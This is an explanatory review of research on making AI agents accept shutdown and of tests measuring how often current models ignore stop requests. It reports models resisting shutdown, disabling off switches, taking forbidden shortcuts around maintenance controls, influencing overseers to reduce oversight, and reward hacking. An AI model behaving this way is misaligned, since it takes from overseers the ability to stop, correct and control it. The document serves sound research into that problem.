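Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which sample responses or whole sessions, score them, and make the actions in high-scoring ones more likely. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible. When the score is the total reward for a session, policy-gradient training has the same objective as the evolution strategy, so Langlois and Everitt's results suggest that a model trained this way can also learn to avoid interruption, although they didn't test policy-gradient methods.

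Switching to Q-learning wouldn't solve the problem for language models, because the proof covers only interruptions that take control away from the agent. A typed stop request leaves the agent in control, so ignoring it is one of the actions that Q-learning compares, and the agent will learn to ignore it if that earns more reward.

A KL penalty can discourage open defiance if the reference policy rarely defies anyone, but it does little to stop a policy from avoiding interruption through behaviour that looks ordinary. Suppose the reference robot goes outside half the time and β is 0.1. The optimal policy under the penalty stays indoors only 2% of the time without interruptions, but 73% of the time with them. The penalty barely discourages this change because the reference robot often stays indoors too.

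Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding every interrupted session is also likely to introduce a bias. For example, if operators mostly interrupt sessions that are going badly, the remaining sessions will make risky methods look better than they are. Another option is to credit an interrupted session with the reward it would probably have earned otherwise. Armstrong proposed this kind of compensation in 2015, and a newer method uses a related idea.

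### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts with an ordinary goal and rewrites its reward so that the agent gains nothing by avoiding shutdown or changes to its goal. The construction has four steps:

1. Reward each action immediately with the agent's own prediction of the total future reward it leads to, and ignore all later rewards. The best actions stay the same, including any that block shutdown.
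2. Let the agent reject shutdown for free. With every action it also chooses whether to accept a shutdown request that might arrive. Now it has no reason to pay for some other way of blocking one.
3. Whichever it chooses, give it the reward predicted for rejecting. It becomes indifferent between accepting and rejecting.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, for accepting.

Suppose finishing a task is worth 10, unplugging the off switch costs 1, and a person is certain to ask the agent to stop. With a bonus of 0.5, the rewards are:

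| Agent's choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone, reject shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the switch alone, accept shutdown | 0 | 10.5 |
| Unplug the switch, reject shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |

Accepting shutdown becomes the best choice instead of rejecting it, and unplugging the switch is never worthwhile. The bonus can be small because the agent no longer loses its predicted reward by accepting. This is the main advantage over a fixed deduction, which the reward from a long queue of tickets could outweigh. If the ticket agent trained on a transformed reward with δ = 0.5, it would reject about one shutdown in 150,000 at β = 0.1, however many steps remained.

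Hudson proves that the transformed goal gives no incentive to avoid shutdown, provided the original goal didn't include avoiding it for its own sake. The agent also performs as well as before until a shutdown request arrives, if the world responds to its actions in the same way whatever its goal. However, the method doesn't discourage the agent from blocking shutdown when blocking has no downside for it, so developers have to ensure that disrupting the off switch has one.

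In the main experiment, an agent had to cross a tile that sent a shutdown signal 90% of the time. It could accept the signal, reject it, or push a button beforehand to disable the tile. After 64 training runs, agents with the transformed reward accepted shutdown in 89% of tests in one environment and 92% in another, about as often as the signal came. Agents in the other four set-ups accepted it less than 10% of the time. In one of those set-ups, the reward for accepting shutdown was four times the reward for reaching the destination, but the agents apparently never found it during training.

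Agents that couldn't reject the signal pushed the disabling button in 62% and 80% of tests, so removing one way of resisting led many of them to use another.

The experiment is small, and Hudson presents the results as preliminary. The method needs a reliable way to distinguish proper from improper shutdown signals, and a prediction of future reward for each action. Errors in the prediction can make the agent worse at its task, but they don't weaken the incentive to accept shutdown as long as training uses the same prediction whether the agent accepts or rejects shutdown.

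### Training agents not to mind when they stop

Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference about how long they run. Such an agent would still prefer good work to bad when comparing runs of the same length. Thornley calls this condition POST, short for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, tests the proposal on game-playing agents and a language model.

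Their agents collect coins in a small grid and can press a button that delays shutdown. Each agent plays the same grid 32 times without remembering its earlier attempts. The reward function, called DReST, multiplies the share of available coins that the agent collects by

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k),

where λ is slightly below 1, i is the number of the current attempt, k is the number of possible run lengths, and a counts how often the agent has already chosen the current length. Suppose λ = 0.9 and there are two lengths. An agent that has chosen the long run ten times in a row gets a multiplier of 0.59 if it does so again and 1.69 if it switches to the short one. It earns most by dividing its choices evenly, and since it can't remember them, it has to choose at random. The share of coins is relative to the most it could have collected in a run of that length, so a longer run doesn't earn more just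 by offering more coins.

Cullen and colleagues measured usefulness as that share of coins, and neutrality as the randomness, in bits, of the choice between lengths. An even split between two lengths scores 1, and a 79:21 split scores about 0.75. The results below are for grids and prompts that the agents hadn't seen in training. PPO and A2C are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms.

| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
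|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent, PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Grid agent, A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The grid agents trained with DReST became more useful as well as more neutral. Cullen and colleagues suspect that acting at random kept the agents from memorising the training grids. The language model had an easier task, choosing from five written courses of action.

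These agents still delay shutdown about half the time when pressing the button costs nothing, so choosing run lengths at random isn't deference. A theorem connects POST to deference. When outcomes are uncertain, an agent that satisfies POST and some other conditions acts as if it couldn't change its chance of being shut down. Suppose a short run yields 5 coins and a long run yields 10, and the agent can spend one coin to raise the chance of a long run from 10% to 90%. An agent that maximises expected coins would pay, because it expects 8.5 coins if it pays and 5.5 if it doesn't. The neutral agent ignores the probabilities and adds the coins it would get from a long run to those from a short run. The total is 9 + 4 = 13 if it pays and 10 + 5 = 15 if it doesn't, so it keeps the coin.

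Cullen and colleagues haven't yet tested whether trained agents behave this way in uncertain environments. They did give the language model 100 scenarios in which it could earn more on average by influencing a human overseer and reducing oversight. The version trained with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the DReST version 47%. This is a large drop, but 47% is about what we would expect from a model that had learned to pick between two options at random. A model that had learned the behaviour in the theorem would never have influenced the overseer.

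The theorem also helps less when an agent can resist without giving anything up. A neutral agent won't sacrifice resources to avoid shutdown, but a coding agent can ignore a message telling it to stop without sacrificing any. A neutral coding agent would have no reason to prefer either obeying the message or ignoring it, so it would still need training to stop when told.

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents worse at their jobs. If a longer run would let an agent collect far more coins, a neutral agent chooses it only half the time, and the loss has no upper limit. This is a large loss when nobody has asked the agent to stop. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves this loss out, though they cite Thornley's argument that agents satisfying the theorem would also be useful in the ordinary sense. Hudson adds that an agent that ignores the probabilities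 of different run lengths may give too much weight to very unlikely ones. For instance, it could plan mainly around a one-in-a-million chance of running for a century.

### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi scores the agent separately on five things, in order of priority: waiting for a person's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with the weights far enough apart that the safety scores dominate.

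If the task score stays between −1 and 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 can satisfy the conditions. Acting without approval changes the score with weight 7 from +1 to −1, so the agent loses 14 points. It could gain at most 13 points on truthfulness, caution and the task combined, so it always waits. This depends on the task score having a limit. The ticket agent's reward has no limit, so no fixed weights would be enough for every queue.

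The weighted sum is still a single number, so it works with an ordinary KL penalty. Waiting always scores at least 1 point more than acting without approval here, which at β = 0.1 reduces the odds of acting without approval by a factor of at least 22,000.

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) go further and argue that evading a shutdown instruction should be infinitely worse than obeying it, so that no amount of task reward could make up for evasion. They also point out that people's preference for shutdown depends on what those people have just said, a simple rule that is hard to learn from ordinary preference data.

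Nayebi proves that deference holds exactly in a single round and approximately when the scores and the planning contain errors. With the weights above, errors of 0.01 in each allow a failure probability of up to 12%. The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. Its conditions can be met only if a reward one step away counts for less than a ninth of its value (a discount factor γ below 1/9). The upper bound on the failure probability also grows at least ninefold with each extra round. The theorem therefore guarantees little about an agent that plans more than a step or two ahead.

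Deference is also unusually demanding in this scheme, because the agent waits for approval before every action. Like the pessimistic imitator, which asks for help when unsure, the agent needs someone available to answer. Nayebi says the framework is not a ready-made solution for current language models.

### Unfamiliar interruptions and later training

Even with direct training, an agent's response to unfamiliar interruptions remains uncertain. A developer could reward the agent for stopping in response to all six kinds of shutdown request in Biyani and colleagues' main tests and still not know how it would respond to a seventh kind.

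Thorstad discusses a pessimistic model of this problem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have produced the best behaviour in training. In unfamiliar situations, most of these functions can favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible because modern systems learn general concepts, so a model that won't steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one. This is a good reply to the claim that training gives no evidence about behaviour in new situations, but it is less reassuring for a developer who needs the agent to stop nearly every time. Thorstad agrees that including many shutdown requests in training could improve safety.

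According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), the researcher Paul Christiano thinks that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance could make corrigibility stable, so that a slightly flawed agent would tend to correct itself. *The Veto Variable* defends the opposite view, that human override hinders an agent whatever its goal, but says that no result yet settles the matter.

Most of the proofs describe an agent that maximises, or nearly maximises, the reward its designers wrote, but a neural network trained on that reward may have learned something else. Hudson argues that the transformation would probably work anyway, because every step of training reinforces accepting shutdown. This prediction about training is plausible, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

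Later training can also erode deference that developers trained directly. Suppose they reduce the rate of ignored stop requests to one in 22 million, then use the resulting model as the reference for another stage that rewards only the task. At β = 0.1, the rate rises back to one in a thousand if carrying on earns 1 more reward than stopping, and to 96% if it earns 2 more. Developers would have to reward deference in every later stage, for instance by mixing stop requests into the new tasks.

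Neutrality between long and short runs is even easier to lose, because KL penalties are best at keeping rare behaviour rare, and a neutral agent chooses both often. If an agent initially chooses each equally often and later training gives 0.5 more reward for the long run, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 chooses the long run 99.3% of the time.

### What the KL penalty still adds

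The same figures show that a KL penalty can complement direct training by preserving part of the improvement. With a gain of 1, the model would have ignored 96% of requests by the end of the task-only stage if it had not first been trained to defer. Without the penalty, that stage would have pushed the rate towards 100%, however much the earlier training had lowered it.

A strong penalty can also hinder training for deference, because it preserves the reference policy's faults along with its strengths. Suppose the reference ignores 20% of stop requests, and the new reward favours stopping by 0.5. The trained policy ignores 0.17% of requests at β = 0.1, but 13% at β = 1. Developers should therefore fix a poor reference before relying on closeness to it.

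*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) combines a KL penalty with a separate, fixed-weight penalty for harmful responses, which applies only when the expected harm exceeds a threshold. Developers could penalize resistance to interruption in the same way. However, if the threshold applied to average resistance, an agent that nearly always obeyed common requests could stay below it while frequently resisting one unusual kind.

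The KL penalty could itself be used to train deference. As another way to make agents neutral, Cullen and colleagues mention penalising divergence from a reference policy that chooses run lengths at random. They preferred DReST because it is easier to scale, but plan to explore scalable versions of the alternatives.

If training rewards stopping more than any form of resistance, deference in the situations it covers no longer depends on the KL penalty. For an interruption not seen in training, the agent's response depends on how well its earlier learned behaviour and its deference training generalise.

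## How reliably current models stop when told

The three views disagree about what training does to deference, but applying any of them requires knowing ε, the probability that the reference policy resists interruption. The examples so far have used an assumed value, usually one in a thousand. Biyani and colleagues measured how often seven current models resist, in tests published in October 2026.

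### Signed stop requests

They drew 50 tasks or sessions at random from each of three sources: SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and SWE-chat (recordings of developers working with coding agents). They sent each model six kinds of stop request at ten points in each session, for a total of 63,000 tests across all models. Every request carried a signature that the model could have checked before deciding whether to stop.

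The models failed to comply with 0.8% of requests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat, but the rates varied a lot between models:

| Model | Developer | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Alibaba | 0.9% | 11.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 3.6% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 0.3% | 3.9% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
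| Grok 4.6 | xAI | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | OpenAI | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 0.07% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who tested Qwen only on SWE-bench would think it about as reliable as Gemini, yet on Terminal-Bench it had the worst rate of all. (The three sources also use different interfaces and scoring rules, so the tasks may not explain the whole difference.)

These figures leave out unclear replies, such as empty or malformed ones, in which the model neither registered a stop nor visibly carried on. On Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek registered a stop in 71.5% of tests, clearly failed to comply in 8.5%, and gave unclear replies in the other 20%. An agent that sends an empty reply may have paused or may be about to resume, so DeepSeek's true failure rate could be anywhere from 8.5% to 28.5%. Fable 5's perfect score on Terminal-Bench also leaves out unclear replies, which it gave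 in 6.1% of tests.

Models might also behave better when they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their average estimate was about 0.95 for SWE-bench and 0.98 for Terminal-Bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, close to the 0.81 they gave transcripts of real use. The SWE-chat results may therefore be the best guide to ordinary work, though these estimates don't show whether the tested models themselves recognised a test.

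### Requests that the model had verified

The tests most relevant to deference are those in which the model asked for a check and learned that the signature was valid.

Fable 5 resisted once in about 8,300 such cases across the three sources. If it were the reference policy and this rate held for every request, it would meet the standard of one in 730 that a penalty with β = 0.5 requires when resisting gains 1 unit of reward. For β = 0.1, the standard is about one in 2.2 million, and a test of this size can't show that a model meets it.

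Other models did worse. On SWE-chat, Qwen resisted 5.4% of the requests it had verified, and on Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek resisted 4.0%. GPT-5.6-Sol never resisted a verified request, but it seldom asked for verification. On Terminal-Bench, it asked in only 7% of tests but stopped in 99.7% of all tests.

Qwen resisted 29% of the Terminal-Bench requests it hadn't verified but only 1.8% of those it had. The models chose when to check, and a model already inclined to stop may also be more inclined to check, so we can't conclude from this difference that checking makes models stop.

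### Requests that the model can't verify

Before adding signatures, Biyani and colleagues sent the same six requests as plain text, with no trusted operator and no way to verify the requests. These runs were smaller, with 300 responses planned per model on each benchmark. Non-compliance was much higher for some models than with signed requests. Qwen reached 47.5% on Terminal-Bench, and Fable 5 reached 23.0%, compared with 0% when the requests were signed.

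Part of this rise comes from a change in counting, because unclear replies count as non-compliance in the plain-text runs. Comparing how often each model registered a stop avoids this problem. The table covers Terminal-Bench.

| Model | Non-compliance, signed | Non-compliance, plain text | Registered stops, signed | Registered stops, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 73.9% | 52.5% |
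| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 71.5% | 93.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 94.1% | 70.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 98.8% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 99.4% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 23.0% | 93.9% | 77.0% |

By this measure, Fable 5's reliability still dropped by 17 points and Qwen's by 21. Surprisingly, DeepSeek stopped far more often without the signature. On SWE-bench, Fable 5 hardly changed, stopping in 97.1% of tests with signatures and 96.3% without.

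Ignoring an unsigned request may not be a failure of deference, because the agent may reasonably suspect that someone other than its operator wrote it. However, in 77% of the non-compliant responses across both benchmarks, the agent registered no decision about the request, so it didn't use the controls provided to raise this or any other objection.

The signed runs also differed in more than the signature. Their instructions identified a trusted operator, and each request ended with a reminder that the agent could verify it. Since GPT-5.6-Sol rarely used the check, much of the effect may come simply from the statement that a request is from the operator.

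Models can also make the opposite mistake and stop for someone with no authority. Biyani and colleagues planted 32 stop requests per model in Terminal-Bench data, again with no means of verification. Gemini stopped for 26, Grok for 15, GPT-5.6-Sol for 12, Fable 5 for one and Qwen for none. The models that best obeyed plain-text requests from the operator were generally also the easiest for an outsider to stop. DeepSeek was a partial exception, doing fairly well on both kinds of request. A KL penalty would tend to preserve either mistake in the reference policy.

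### Reasons for carrying on

Biyani and colleagues used another model to sort the explanations that agents gave for not stopping in the signed tests. On Terminal-Bench, agents called the request suspicious in 39% of non-compliant responses, although few of these agents had used the signature check. In another 22%, agents put the task first. On SWE-chat, putting the task first was the most common reason, at 26%. On SWE-bench, agents gave no reason in 52% of non-compliant responses, said the work was nearly finished in 14%, and put the task first in 12%.

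If training had rewarded a model for completing tasks, we would expect it to give unfinished work as its reason for not stopping. But the reason a model gives may not be the real cause of its behaviour, and a model could put the task first because of how it reads its instructions, even without such training.

Some failures look more like misunderstandings. When Kimi was told that it had used 95% of its token budget and must stop, it treated the order as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." On SWE-chat, 18.5% of the non-compliant responses accepted the order and asked for no delay, but then selected the option that postpones shutdown. When the request was simply "Stop now, please", nearly half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat did this.

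The timing of the request also mattered, but not consistently. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the session to 1.2% in the last, and more agents said late in the session that they had nearly finished. We might expect this rise if training rewarded only finished work. On Terminal-Bench, the rate peaked around the middle, and Qwen's fell from 22% at the start to 3% at the end, largely because it became less suspicious of the requests. SWE-chat showed no clear trend. Position was measured as a share of the recorded messages, which may be a poor guide to how much work remains.

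### One model, many values of ε

A model's ε varies between settings. Qwen failed to comply with 0.2% of plain requests to stop on SWE-bench. On Terminal-Bench, it failed to comply with 27.5% of requests that cited a production incident, but only 2.3% of requests stating that the task had been cancelled.

These differences would matter a great deal if Qwen were the reference policy for further training. Suppose resisting gains 1 unit of reward and β = 0.5. The two-action rule then raises a resistance rate of 0.2% to about 1.5%, and a rate of 27.5% to about 74%. Because how well the same penalty preserves deference would depend so heavily on the setting, a developer needs to measure ε for the tasks and requests that the agent will face.

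Even within one setting, the average rate of resistance isn't enough to predict what training will do. For example, two reference policies could both resist 1% of stop requests. The first has a 1% chance of resisting any request, while the second always resists one request in a hundred and never resists the others. If resisting earns 1 more unit of reward than complying and β = 0.1, the best policy trained from the first resists 99.6% of the time. The best policy trained from the second still resists only 1% of the time, because the KL penalty rules out any response to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

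Real models presumably fall between these two. Biyani and colleagues spread their tests over many points in many sessions, which is a good way to estimate an average. They would need to send the same request at the same point many times to tell the two kinds of reference apart.

The wording of a prompt can change ε without further training. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a setting in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had seen models resist shutdown. The researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning and concluded that the model was mistakenly trying to finish what it treated as its main goal. The resistance disappeared when they made clear in the prompt that complying with shutdown took priority. This is encouraging for developers because a clear instruction is easy to add, but a low ε measured with that instruction may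 not apply when someone leaves it out.

### Rules that limit an agent without a stop request

An agent may also have to follow a standing rule, such as pausing during maintenance, even when nobody messages it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) studied ten models in seven simulated office tasks, each with an approved procedure and a shortcut. In some tasks the shortcut interfered with shutdown or maintenance controls, and in others it took someone else's money or computing resources.

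The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. This figure combines several kinds of behaviour and includes some conditions in which the rules allowed the shortcut, so it isn't a rate of refusing to stop. A later audit found that three of the 86 cases were probably errors by the automatic scorer. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none.

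The researchers tested what made shortcuts more common. When the approved procedure worked and the rules forbade the shortcut, models took it in 4 of 210 runs. When the approved procedure could not succeed, they took it in 37 of 210, an increase of 15.7 percentage points. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When models took the shortcut, they had usually tried the approved procedure first.

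The blocked condition is most like interrupting a coding agent mid-task, because following the rule means failing the task. A reference policy could therefore seem very deferential in tests where obeying is easy, but much less so in tests where obeying means giving up the task.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show why developers should test compliance with standing rules and direct orders separately. The model failed to comply with at most 1.1% of the signed stop requests in Biyani and colleagues' tests, but took the shortcut in 16.7% of its runs in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' study. Reminding the model of the rule may close some of this gap. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked condition with the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs without a reminder, and in 4 of 18 when the prompt reminded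 them to report an obstacle instead of breaking the rules.

### RLHF and stated wishes to avoid shutdown

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues gave language models questionnaires about their preferences. According to Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, models with more RLHF training expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. This gave early support to the idea that reinforcement learning might weaken deference, though what models write when asked may differ from what an agent does when told to stop.

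If the training included a strong KL penalty, the finding would count against the view that the penalty preserves deference. Perez worked at Anthropic, which had described its RLHF method earlier that year in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). That method included a KL penalty, but with β = 0.001. The researchers thought it probably had very little effect and might be unnecessary.

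The divergence from the reference policy was typically below 100 nats, so the penalty deducted less than 0.1 units of reward in total. On this reward scale, a difference of 0.1 between two responses means people would prefer the higher-scoring one about 52.5% of the time, so even a barely noticeable preference could outweigh the whole penalty.

We can't be certain that Perez and colleagues trained their models this way. If they did, their result is evidence about RLHF with almost no penalty, and we can't infer from it what a stronger penalty would have done.

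### Why released models can't isolate the penalty

It would be convenient to settle the question by comparing released models trained with different penalties. But these models differ in many other ways, including their size, their reference policies, the tasks that earned reward, and whether anyone trained them to stop. Biyani and colleagues sent a plain, unsigned request to stop to 19 models on SWE-bench. Anthropic's Sonnet 5 failed to comply in 44% of tests and its Opus 5 in none. Qwen 3.5 9B failed in 78%, and the larger, newer Qwen 3.8 27B in 6%. Any of those differences might explain these gaps. (With 50 tests per model, a score of zero is also consistent with a true rate of almost 6%.)

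Small choices in the training data can also matter. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that training on examples of the same self-preserving behaviour produced different amounts of it in later tests, depending on how the examples were written.

Released models are also the end of a training process. Their rates of resistance result from whatever penalty and rewards the developer used, so they are closer to ε′ than to ε. These rates are direct evidence about ε only if a developer uses one of these models as the reference for another round of training.

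No published experiment appears to have varied β and measured how reliably the resulting models stop when told. To isolate the penalty's effect, researchers would have to train several copies of one reference policy on the same tasks, changing only β, and then send the same stop requests to every copy and to the reference. They would also have to compare copies that had learned the tasks equally well, because a strong penalty could preserve deference just by preventing the model from learning much.

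The nearest experiments measured behaviour other than stopping when told. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) varied the weight of a reverse KL term from 0.01 to 1 and measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. The model hacked the reward in 42% to 55% of cases without the term and in at most 0.7% with it at any weight, except under one prompt, where the rate was 7.6% at the lowest weight and fell as the weight increased. Raising the weight mainly made the model less accurate.

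*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found a steadier trade-off in supervised training on another model's outputs. Raising the KL weight from 0.5 to 5 cut the share of misaligned responses from 26% to 3.6%, but a measure of how faithfully the model learned what it was supposed to learn also fell by 12 percentage points. A penalty aimed at the unwanted trait reduced misaligned responses to 6.5% with no measurable loss.

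The smallest weight was nearly enough in the first experiment, but the second needed a much larger one. We therefore can't assume that a value of β that suppressed another unwanted behaviour would also preserve stopping.

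## Whether closeness on training prompts carries over to stop requests

The trained policy starts out resisting interruption as often as the reference policy does. How often it resists after training depends partly on how often training includes an interruption, because the penalty compares the two policies only on the prompts that come up. An operator might interrupt one training session in a thousand, or none.

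### When interruptions are rare

If training optimises the penalised objective exactly, the rarity of stop requests doesn't affect how often the trained policy resists them. If one episode in 1,000 contains a stop request, the reward for resisting counts for a thousandth as much in the average, but so does the KL divergence that resisting adds, so the trade-off between them is unchanged. For example, if the reference policy resists 0.1% of the time, resisting increases reward by 1, and β = 0.1, the trained policy resists 96% of the time, whether requests appear in half of all episodes or in one in a million.

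This assumes that training can adjust the response to each prompt separately, given unlimited time. In a real run, the agent might never be rewarded for resisting. If one episode in 1,000 contains a request and the reference ignores one request in 1,000, the agent initially ignores a request and collects the reward in only one episode in a million. A run of 100,000 episodes would then have about a 90% chance of never including such an episode. Deference can therefore last for a while because rewarded resistance is so rare that the agent hasn't experienced it, rather than because of the penalty.

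A limit on the average KL divergence is a much weaker safeguard for rare situations. If the reference policy resists 0.1% of stop requests and the trained policy resists all of them, the trained policy diverges from the reference by 6.9 nats at each request. If one episode in 1,000 contains a request, this adds only 0.007 nats to the average. To guarantee that the agent resists at most 1% of requests, the developer would have to cap the average at about 0.000014 nats per episode. That cap would allow hardly any learning, since an agent that solves half its tasks could improve only to about 50.3%.

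Whether the policy uses its budget to resist depends on what else it could gain with that budget. When the budget limits the policy, it has the same effect as a penalty with some β, and the rarity of stop requests again cancels out. But suppose the reference fixes 10% of bugs and the budget is 2.5 nats per episode. Fixing every bug takes 2.3 nats. The policy can also ignore every stop request and still have almost 0.2 nats left, so the budget doesn't discourage resistance.

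### When training contains no interruptions

If no training episode contains a stop request, the training objective doesn't depend on how the agent responds to one. A policy stored as a table, with a separate entry for each situation, would keep the reference's response because training would never change that entry. But a neural network uses the same weights in every situation, so training it to fix bugs can also change what it does when someone says "stop".

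Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, explain why a KL penalty may not prevent this. Let u be the change in the network's weights. For small changes, the average KL divergence on the training prompts is approximately

½ uᵀFu,

where F is the Fisher information matrix. It measures how strongly each direction of change in the weights alters the model's responses to those prompts. If a direction barely alters them, training can move the weights a long way in that direction with almost no penalty. When no training prompt contains a stop message, a change that affects only the response to stop messages is a direction of this kind.

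Including stop requests among the training prompts doesn't entirely solve the problem when the reference is very deferential. Suppose one weight sets the log-odds of resisting, and the reference resists 0.1% of the time. The approximation predicts that moving this weight far enough to produce 50% resistance adds only 0.024 nats per request. The true figure is 2.8 nats, because the approximation fails for such a large change. So the penalty eventually becomes substantial, but it does little to limit the early drift, while resistance is still rare.

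A limit on divergence also applies only in the context where the divergence was measured. Latif and colleagues trained a model with a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests, computed the KL penalty with that prompt in place, and then tested the model without it. By Pinsker's inequality, a small divergence with the prompt limits how much the rate of harmful answers can change with the prompt, but not without it, because the same change in the weights could leave responses nearly identical in one context and alter them greatly in the other. Likewise, if an agent trains under one set of instructions and receives stop requests under another, a small divergence under the first does not limit how much its responses to those requests can change.

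Context can greatly change a model's behavior even without further training. When Latif and colleagues reworded harmful requests in 20 styles, the most effective style raised the share that one small Qwen model fulfilled from 13.1% to 91.5%.

### A safety experiment with little carry-over

The system-prompt experiment used VibeThinker-3B, a small open model trained for reasoning. Latif and colleagues trained it on 1,000 prompts with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. They rewarded it for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones, and applied a KL penalty with β = 0.04.

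With the safety prompt, the model's average score on validation prompts rose from 0.845 at step 50 to 0.906 at step 150. Without it, the model gave unsafe responses 15.4% of the time before training and 15.2% at step 150 (95% confidence interval for the change: −1.9 to +1.6 percentage points). The experiment shows that an improvement in one context may not appear in another. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning erodes safety, since the training aimed to make the model safer.

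The recorded KL divergence stayed below about 0.0019 nats per token, but responses were typically 750 to 800 tokens long, so it could amount to nearly 1.5 nats per response. Pinsker's inequality would then allow the unsafe rate to change by more than 80 percentage points, even with the safety prompt. The penalty also didn't prevent an apparent side effect, a fall in the model's score on 200 mathematics problems from 93.0% to 88.0%. The score fell mostly because the model more often failed to give a final answer, and the fall was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.052).

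In the same study, Latif and colleagues tested another method that did carry over. They tried random changes to the weights, moved the model towards those that scored well, and at every step pulled the weights slightly back towards their starting values. Without the safety prompt, the unsafe rate was 9.9% with this pull and 13.8% without it. The pull opposes movement in every direction equally, whatever the training prompts contain, so it would also restrain changes that appear only after a stop request.

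That makes it an interesting alternative to a KL penalty, but the evidence is weak. Latif and colleagues ran each method only once and trained GRPO on different data, so we can't attribute its worse result to the KL penalty. We also can't infer a limit on behaviour change from a limit on weight change without knowing how sensitive the behaviour is to the weights, which they didn't measure.

They also tracked safety through the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model with published intermediate versions. One branch of its training produces an "Instruct" model, and another a "Think" model that reasons at length before answering. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each version answered harmfully, on two sets of test prompts.

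| Version | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Both branches became much safer than the base model, but the Instruct model's rate on AILuminate then doubled between SFT and the end of training. A repeat test of the SFT version gave 5.4% instead of 4.8%, so random variation is unlikely to explain the doubling. On SORRY-Bench, the repeat test gave 3.9%, the same as the final model. An intermediate stage of preference training raised the rates in both branches, so reinforcement learning wasn't the only possible cause. The stages used different data and objectives, and we can't tell from these rates how much staying close to an earlier version would have helped.

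### Ordinary-looking data that affects shutdown behaviour

Training on one subject can change seemingly unrelated behaviour. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, assembled 6,575 small datasets for supervised fine-tuning, each of which increased one of eight target behaviours. Many looked like ordinary training data. For example, after training on one set of everyday questions and answers, a model responded to criticism with repeated apologies. Machine learning researchers who read a selection of the datasets correctly named an induced behaviour in 63% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

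One of the eight behaviours was resistance to shutdown. In most of these tests, a user tells the model it will be shut down, paused or replaced. The model counts as resisting if it argues for staying on, tries to delay or reverse the decision, or tries to make the user feel guilty.

Ye and colleagues later expanded the collection to 18 behaviours and retrained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on 540 of the datasets, 30 for each behaviour. They tested every resulting model for all 18 behaviours. Among the datasets that again produced their intended effect, 71% increased resistance to shutdown, a higher share than for any other behaviour. An increase counted only if it was well above what they saw after training on random samples of ordinary data.

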